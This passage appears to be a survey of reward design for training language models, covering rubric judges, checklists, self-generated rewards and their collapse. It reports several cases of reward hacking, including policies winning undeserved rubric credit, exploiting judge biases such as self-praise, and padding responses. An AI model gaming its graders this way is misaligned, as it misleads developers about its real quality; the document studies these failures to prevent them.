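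A veto does change how some responses rank. In the method that *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes for training models to answer questions about images, a confirmed fault cancels all the credit from positive criteria. With the weights above, the simple formula would give 0.5 to a response that meets all three criteria, including the negative one, and 0.375 to a response that meets only the second. A veto would reduce the first response's score to 0, ranking it below the other.

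Some designers give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating instead of using a formula. This avoids choosing numerical weights but makes it harder to see why a response got its score.

### The first results, and the value of a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI models the reference answers and had them write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the judge. For comparison, they had the same judge rate responses from 1 to 10 with no rubric, both with and without the reference answer.

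They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The best version, in which the judge read the rubric and gave an overall rating, scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer. On the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, the relative gain was 7%. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so the gain there can't come from a judge's taste in prose. The advantage over models trained on ratings made with the reference answer was small. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

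A second experiment compared sources of rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
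| Rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A model given a good answer can apparently write rubrics as useful as those of physicians, at far lower cost. When the rubrics were written without the reference answer, the score fell by 3.9 points. These weaker rubrics still outperformed ratings made with a reference answer, but only by 0.3 points, a difference Gunjal and colleagues call significant. When six models wrote rubrics without reference answers, scores ranged from 31.1% to 34.2%. Much of the value of these rubrics therefore seems to come from the reference answer, so they are less suitable for subjects where nobody has written one.

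The details of the rubrics had a fairly small effect on the score. Using only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the listed faults left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the faults were poorly chosen, because a model has trouble predicting another model's mistakes.

### Checklists drawn from flawed attempts

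One way to find likely faults is to look at actual responses. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, had four small models respond to 130,000 instructions from real users. For each instruction, a 72-billion-parameter model read the responses, which varied in quality, and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions covering the ways a response could fail.

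The large model also served as the judge. It scored each checklist item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are bad at checks such as counting letters, so the model also wrote a program for each item that could be checked exactly. The program's result counted for half of that item's score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of response pairs instead of sampling new responses as the model changes. The model wrote two responses to each instruction, and the one with the higher checklist score became the preferred response. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item.

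| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork reward model | Same judge, no checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.0% | 75.8% | 73.0% | 77.3% |
| FollowBench | 71.4% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| InFoBench | 78.1% | 82.0% | 76.1% | 84.1% |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3% | 55.1% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 44.8% | 28.8% | 36.2% |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows explicit requirements. The last two test general conversation, and their scores are how often a judge prefers the model's response to one from a version of GPT-4. The last two columns use the same judge, so they give the most informative comparison. Adding the checklist raised the score on every benchmark, by between 3.6 and 8.0 points. The claim in the paper's title holds for explicit requirements, but the Skywork reward model did better in general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

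Checklists written from the instruction alone were less useful. They gave 72.8% on FollowBench and 74.3% on IFEval, which is slightly below the untrained model, though they did just as well on InFoBench.

In an early version of the method, the policy also hacked the reward by sometimes describing the response it was supposed to write instead of writing it. The researchers added a maximum-weight criterion to every checklist for whether the response addresses the request directly, without irrelevant material, and in a suitable tone.

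### How developers combine rules and rubrics

Technical reports from 2026 describe reward systems that use language-model judges alongside rules. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, models that output a score, and models that write a judgment. According to the report, rules are precise but can only cover what a deterministic program can express. The developers also added human-written responses to the training because models trained only on model-written text tend to become wordy and formulaic.

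*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) assigns a different reward to each kind of task. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, and a model checks answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended tasks, a judge compares the response with a fixed reference response. Only research reports get a rubric, and the judge marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. *AgentOmnia* (2026) sends each response to rules, to a rubric judge or to both. If a rule fails to run, a language model evaluates the response instead.

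Rubrics can also add detail where a checker already exists. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers read failed attempts and wrote a rubric for the whole process of repairing a program. The rubric covers things the project's own tests can't show, such as whether the model reproduced the fault first and tested its fix afterward.

DeepSeek appears to have changed its approach. *DeepSeek-R1* explained why the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning. The later DeepSeek-V4 uses rubric-guided data and a reward model that writes out its judgments for tasks that are hard to verify, according to Shan and Shao (2026) in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a study in which combining checkable rewards for questions with definite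 answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. The developers' reports show that rubrics are practical in large training runs, but the reports are weak evidence of how much rubrics contribute, because many other things change between models.

### When the judge gives the wrong verdict

A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge marks a criterion incorrectly, or because the rubric omits something important. Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 units without saying why, but the judge decides that it explained the partial dose. A better judge would correct that error. But if the response also recommends a harmful drug that no criterion mentions, the reward will be too high even if the judge marks every criterion correctly.

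Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, designed their experiments to separate these two problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with GRPO, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three much stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the same responses against the same rubrics but did not influence training. Any difference between the judge's score and the panel's therefore had to come from how they applied the rubrics.

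Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just started marking as met. They calculated the share that were wrongly credited, meaning that all three panel models rejected the credit.

| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong share of new credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
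| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training came from learning to get credit it didn't deserve. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in the same way.

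Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the response never said. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes but in nearly the same proportions, so the mistakes probably reflect a general difficulty of grading with rubrics.

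#### How quickly a policy finds a bias

An ordinary judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known bias. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge grades the response normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the response has a certain feature, which can be particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the response itself.

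The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two data sets, one for instruction following and one taken from HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover. The table shows the instruction-following runs in which the policy exploited the bias. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on a separate instruction-following benchmark.

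| Added bias | Association with good responses | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | 33.3 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Particular format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The second column is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, calculated by dividing the odds that a good response had the feature by the odds that a poor one did. A policy starts exploiting a bias sooner if the feature already tends to occur in good responses, because ordinary training then makes the feature more common. In the HealthBench runs, exploitation also began sooner at higher ratios, starting at steps 68, 91 and 460 for ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm on both data sets, so a short trial run may miss a bias that does serious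 damage later.

Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bias, apparently because the format was difficult for such a small model. The model succeeded in only 66% of attempts when asked for the format directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. CHERRL probably overstates how quickly policies exploit real judges, because an extra 0.5 for one feature is a large bonus.

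#### Better verdicts, and rubrics that keep changing

The obvious remedy is a more accurate judge. Developers can train one, as the KAT-Coder-V2.5 team did after finding that a model without this training didn't follow their rubric strictly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained its judge first on people's marks and explanations for each criterion, then with reinforcement learning on a wider range of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) returns part of the scoring to a program. If a criterion depends on a definite value, such as a dose, the judge only extracts the value from the response, and the program scores it. Researchers disagree about whether such accuracy is worth the effort, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards.

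Another option is to stop training before the damage occurs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that requires no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising until the end, so it could not show when to stop.

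*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the rubric harder to exploit by removing a random subset of its criteria at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is absent. At least three criteria always remain, and the grader applies the same ones to every response to a prompt, so the scores are comparable.

Randomly removing criteria adds more noise to an advantage that comes from one criterion than to an equal advantage spread over several. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead of its group because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both responses are 2 points ahead on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 point for the second. The noisier updates should slow the learning of tricks aimed at one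 criterion, although Yang, Guo and colleagues treat this as a motivation for the method, not an established explanation.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded responses to prompts from other benchmarks. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400 to 600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400 to 600 |
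|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Across three model sizes, dropout improved the late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It had little effect on the peak scores, so its main benefit is a slower decline. In science, even the best late score with dropout is about 10 points below the peak without it. A developer who could occasionally use a strong judge for grading would gain more by stopping training at the peak. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical model slightly worse than removing none. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

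Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which gave better results in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses in a group instead lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

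### When the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether accurate verdicts are enough. They had the panel compare responses from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

The panel also rated five qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

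| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% depended on the absence of a fault or required the judge to check that a statement was true. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

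A stronger judge can't correct this, because the judge only answers the questions in the rubric. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine ask whether the response mentions a particular fact, and one asks whether it avoids a particular error. A short, accurate response that mentions four of the facts and avoids the error scores 0.5. A long response mentions seven of the facts, makes the error and adds three false statements that no criterion covers. It scores 0.7. A perfect judge would give the same scores, so training would favor the long response. Each extra sentence might satisfy another criterion and will rarely lower the score, so training encourages the policy to keep adding them.

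This imbalance is hard to avoid. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading or irrelevant. The imbalance may also explain why removing the faults from the rubrics made no difference in the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, if the policy rarely committed those faults.

The trained policy improved on HealthBench, so judges without a rubric may be unreliable too, and may simply prefer short answers. But physicians' rubrics on HealthBench also put 76.1% of their weight on presence, and judges without a rubric also preferred the original model there. Using a more accurate judge for training, GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini, reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without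 a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a better-balanced rubric, so they have shown that the imbalance correlates with the decline, not that it causes it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger conflict. Rubric training raised a model's coverage of the listed content by 5.5 points but lowered its score on a set of physician criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When the grader came from the same model family as the training judge, coverage seemed to rise by 17.7 points and the physician score to fall by only 8.2, so grading with a related model can hide most of the decline.

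#### Repairing the rubric before training

The easiest fix is to add a general criterion, as Viswanathan and colleagues did. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a criterion for whether the content was appropriate raised the physician score from 26.0 to 34.2, still far below the untrained model's score.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions by attacking each rubric before any training takes place. In one of their examples, a response says that Paris is the capital of France and that it is in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, uses several language-model agents to find and repair such gaps:

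1. An attacker writes a response that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect.
2. The usual judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The usual judge confirms that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

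The process needs no reference answer. It repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row change nothing. The number of criteria barely increases (from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric on one benchmark), so the improvement comes mostly from better criteria.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt scored the better response higher 70.1% of the time on average, counting ties as half. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. Most of the gain disappeared when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual responses (71.7%), or when responses were written without deliberate defects (72.8%).

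The researchers then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts, using rubrics from five methods. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Its rubrics raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 33.6%. The score reached 30.2% with the unrepaired rubrics and 32.4% with the best rival's. Another rival, ChasingTail, was slightly ahead of RubricArmor without the length adjustment but reached only 31.9% with it, which suggests that some of its gain came from longer responses.

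This is only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compare finished policies, so their results don't show whether reward and response quality diverge later in a long run, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues. The attacker also has only seven rounds per prompt, while a policy samples responses throughout training and may find a gap that the attacker missed.

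## The case for rewards that need no reference answer

Self-generated rewards require questions but no reference answers, tests or rubrics. Their advocates expect the supply of reference answers to run out. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that human evaluation gets more expensive as reasoning traces grow longer, and that experts may need a model's help to find errors in tasks at the limit of their own ability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, consider future models whose work people could not easily judge. Questions without reference answers are plentiful, and He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare the hope behind these rewards to the success of pretraining, which turned huge amounts of unlabeled text into useful ability.

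Models tend to be less confident and less consistent on questions they get wrong. If a policy gives the same answer in 14 of 16 attempts, that answer is more likely to be right than one it gives in 3 of 16. Rewarding agreement or confidence should therefore reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Majority voting

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on the same questions they will test it on, without using the answers. For each question, they sample 64 responses and take the most frequent answer as the label. They then run GRPO on 32 of those responses, rewarding the ones whose answer matches the label.

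The table shows accuracy before and after training. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark. AMC is a set of competition problems easier than AIME's.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% to 40.2% | 35.6% to 68.1% | 46.7% to 83.4% | 29.1% to 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% to 24.0% | 32.6% to 59.3% | 55.8% to 83.2% | 33.2% to 37.7% |
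| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6% to 10.0% | 23.3% to 32.3% | 48.6% to 63.7% | 30.8% to 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% to 46.7% | 57.8% to 69.1% | 82.3% to 89.3% | 48.1% to 53.0% |

Training on majority labels produces large gains in math. On MATH-500, it did almost as well as training on the real answers to the same questions. After a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on AMC, its average single attempt was over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Copying the original votes could not have achieved this. The trainer takes a new vote at every step, so the labels improve along with the policy.

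Some of the improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 25.9% of problems at the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but 36.3% at the middle level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of these problems, with responses averaging 624 tokens. Apparently it had been rambling, and training taught it to finish its answers. On the hardest level, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Even random rewards have improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so gains with that model are weak evidence that a reward is informative.

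Voting still requires some checking, because a program has to decide whether two answers match. If it counts "12" and "12.0" separately, the right answer can lose the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable matching rule. One method they review, EMPO, groups responses by meaning and rewards each response based on the size of its group.

### Mostly right rewards from mostly wrong labels

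When Zuo and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. A hypothetical group of eight responses to a question whose answer is 70 shows how this can happen.

| Final answer | Number of responses | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
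| 70 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five different wrong answers | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are correct, because a wrong answer should get 0 and does so as long as it differs from the label. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". All the rewards are correct if the label is right. If the label is a wrong majority answer that makes up a share m of the responses, and the right answer makes up a share c, then the share of correct rewards is 1 − m − c.

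On AIME, the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of the responses. If c is close to zero whenever the label is wrong, we would expect a reward accuracy of about

0.37 + 0.63 × (1 − 0.166) ≈ 0.90

which is close to the measured 92%.

This accuracy is a less reliable foundation for training than Zuo and colleagues suggest, because most of the responses were wrong and should get a reward of 0 anyway. The model solved about 13% of the problems before training, so a reward that was always 0 would have been about 87% accurate, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example, all the positive rewards are among the three wrong ones, and the update makes 25 more likely and 70 less likely. Most of the useful signal therefore has to come from the questions with right labels. On the others, training reinforces a wrong answer unless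 progress on other questions changes the vote.

Voting also ignores how close the vote was, so an answer that wins with 16% of the votes becomes the label just like one that wins with 90%. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this and adds that the most frequent answer on hard problems may reflect a systematic error. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. As recently as November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

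### Confidence as the reward

A trainer can also measure confidence within a single response, without extracting an answer or taking a vote. Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, rewards self-certainty. This measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response:

self-certainty = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ)

KL(U ‖ πₜ) = −(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log( |V| · πₜ(j) )

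T is the number of tokens in the response, |V| is the vocabulary size, πₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t, and U gives every token the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ.

Other methods use entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The reward is the negative of the average entropy:

H(πₜ) = −Σⱼ πₜ(j) · log πₜ(j)

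reward = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(πₜ)

The table compares the two measures for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH and compared three rewards. LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval test programming.

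| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% | 37.7% |
| Match with the reference answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 40.3% |
| Majority voting | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% | 37.9% |

As a reward, self-certainty did slightly worse than the reference answers in mathematics but clearly better in programming, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding the whole response encourages more detailed reasoning. After training, the model often reasoned in words before writing code.

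Self-certainty also improved the model faster at first. After ten steps, the model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH-500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for training with reference answers. But the self-certainty scores were slightly lower by the end of the run, so the remaining steps didn't improve the model's mathematics.

When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to compute the reward, the policy learned around step 100 to append an already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy gave these responses high scores, and accuracy collapsed. Using the current policy to compute the reward avoided this during their experiment, which lasted 150 steps according to Gupta and Joshi.

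Entropy rewards also produced strong early results. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on five benchmarks for several model families. Some of the largest gains came from math models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow instructions well. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response was the best indicator of accuracy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained on a single unlabeled example. According to *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), ten steps of this training improved the model more than reinforcement learning on thousands of examples.

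*Explore Briefly, Then Decide* also describes a method that minimizes entropy without changing the model's parameters. With it, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. These rewards probably work mainly by bringing out abilities the model already has, since one example can't teach a model much mathematics and a method that doesn't change the parameters can't teach it anything.

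### How training favors the initial majority

He, Zuo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Consider one question and the majority-vote reward. Training maximizes the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. For a fixed reward, the best new policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by e^(1/β). The others are multiplied by 1. If p is the majority answer's share of the probability, its new share is

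p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1, the multiplier is about 2.72, so a share of 0.40 becomes 1.087 / (1.087 + 0.60), or 0.64. If the next three steps also reach their optimum, the share rises to 0.83, 0.93 and then 0.97, whether or not the answer is right.

In this calculation, each step penalizes distance from the policy at the start of that step. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the optimal share would stay at 0.64. In practice this would give little protection, because β is usually small. Zhao and colleagues used 0.005 in their main experiments, which would make the multiplier e^200 with a 0/1 reward.

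The theorem states that the majority answer's share converges to 1, so the policy eventually gives only the answer that was most frequent at the start. Responses that reach this answer keep their relative probabilities. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the same answer remains the most frequent throughout training. This is more likely with many samples per question.
- **Effective learning:** every update increases the majority answer's share. The proof uses a slightly stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

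If every step reaches its optimum, the share left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) at each step, or about 0.37 when β = 1. Real updates are much smaller but move in the same direction. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 responses per step. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The majority answer stayed the same throughout training on all four problems. The researchers only sketch a proof for most of the other self-generated rewards, and the sketch does not cover self-certainty.

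The theorem implies that training on one question cannot beat the original model's majority vote on that question. But the theorem treats each question separately. In a real model, training on one question can change the most frequent answer to another, which breaks the first assumption. This apparently helped on AMC, where the trained model beat the original vote by more than 20 points, but it can also make training collapse.

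### Early gains, then collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with the true answers. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

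Poor settings did not cause the collapse. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, penalty strength and number of responses per question for five rewards, and almost every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed by about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | How it is computed | What happened |
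|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1 for the most frequent answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance from uniform probabilities | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Product of the response's token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the response's tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Negative of the average entropy | Repetition |

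Unlike a likelihood reward, the probability reward scores the policy's own response. The product of the response's token probabilities shrinks with every added token, so the policy can raise its reward by writing shorter responses.

Averaging removes this incentive but creates another. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5. If the policy adds 300 tokens of repeated text, which are easy to predict and average −0.01, the average rises to −0.13, so useless text has improved the reward. Majority voting avoids both problems because it depends only on final answers. Self-certainty declined slowly too, which He, Zuo and colleagues attribute to a weaker push toward confident predictions.

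#### One problem at a time

He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether training corrected errors by training the model on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one per run, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 runs, training did not change whether the model's greedy answer was correct. In the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong. The model became more confident in all three.

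Improvement depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually right. That response can be right even when greedy decoding is wrong, because greedy decoding may miss a response that is more probable overall. In the two runs that improved, the highest-reward response was usually right, so training moved the model toward the right answer.

Training on one problem can also correct another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong and trained on each separately. Two problems went from wrong to right even when they were outside the training set. However, the same two had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

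#### Some models last longer

How long training lasts depends on the model. With majority voting on DAPO-17k, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of the Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces kept a reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

He, Zuo and colleagues turn this difference into a test for choosing a model to train. They train each candidate with majority voting until fewer than 1% of its rewards are right. Among seven models, those that took longer to reach that point gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training runs. Developers can therefore use self-generated rewards to choose a model even when the final training uses a checker.

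### Small data sets and training at test time

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training stays stable. He, Zuo and colleagues trained with majority voting for 600 steps on random subsets of DAPO-17k. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

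Training at test time usually involves few problems, so it benefits from this stability. When the researchers trained on the 40 problems in AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then leveled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. When they trained on all of DAPO-17k with the same batch size, accuracy rose and then fell, as usual. This helps explain why Zuo and colleagues saw large gains while others saw collapse.

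Wrong labels did little harm in one small data set. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems, selected because its majority answer before training was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The model may have memorized the 32 wrong answers while also learning something general, such as how to finish its answers.

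Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models trained at test time with majority voting. Average accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve only 0.7%. The averages could stay flat or rise because the models became more reliable on problems they already solved some of the time. This tradeoff may be acceptable for a single test, but it is a poor basis for further training.

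### Why more problems make collapse more likely

To explain why more data makes training less stable, He, Zuo and colleagues suggest that a small data set leads only to local memorization, while a large one changes the policy more broadly. Consistent with this, the policy moved about twice as far from the original model with 512 problems as with 32. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a more precise mechanism.

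Suppose every problem has two possible answers, + and −. Half of the problems currently favor + and half favor −. Some parameters affect only one problem, but others move all the answers in the same direction, such as a general bias toward +. The log-odds of answering + to problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λ · v

where uᵢ belongs to that problem, v is shared, and λ determines how strongly v affects each problem. With N problems and a learning rate η, the average change per update is

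change in zᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems)

If the trainer takes three samples per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of answering +. F is positive when + is the majority answer and negative when − is, so the problem's own term makes its majority answer more likely. The shared term is zero as long as the two halves balance.

The table shows what happens when chance shifts all the answers slightly toward +.

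| Probability of + in the two halves | After the shift | Average of F | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.65 and 0.45 | +0.022 | It grows |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.92 and 0.12 | −0.009 | It shrinks |

When the policy is uncertain, a shift toward + strengthens the push from problems that favor + and weakens the push from those that favor −, so the imbalance reinforces itself. When the policy is confident, the opposite happens. For this reward, the boundaries between the two cases are at probabilities of 0.21 and 0.79.

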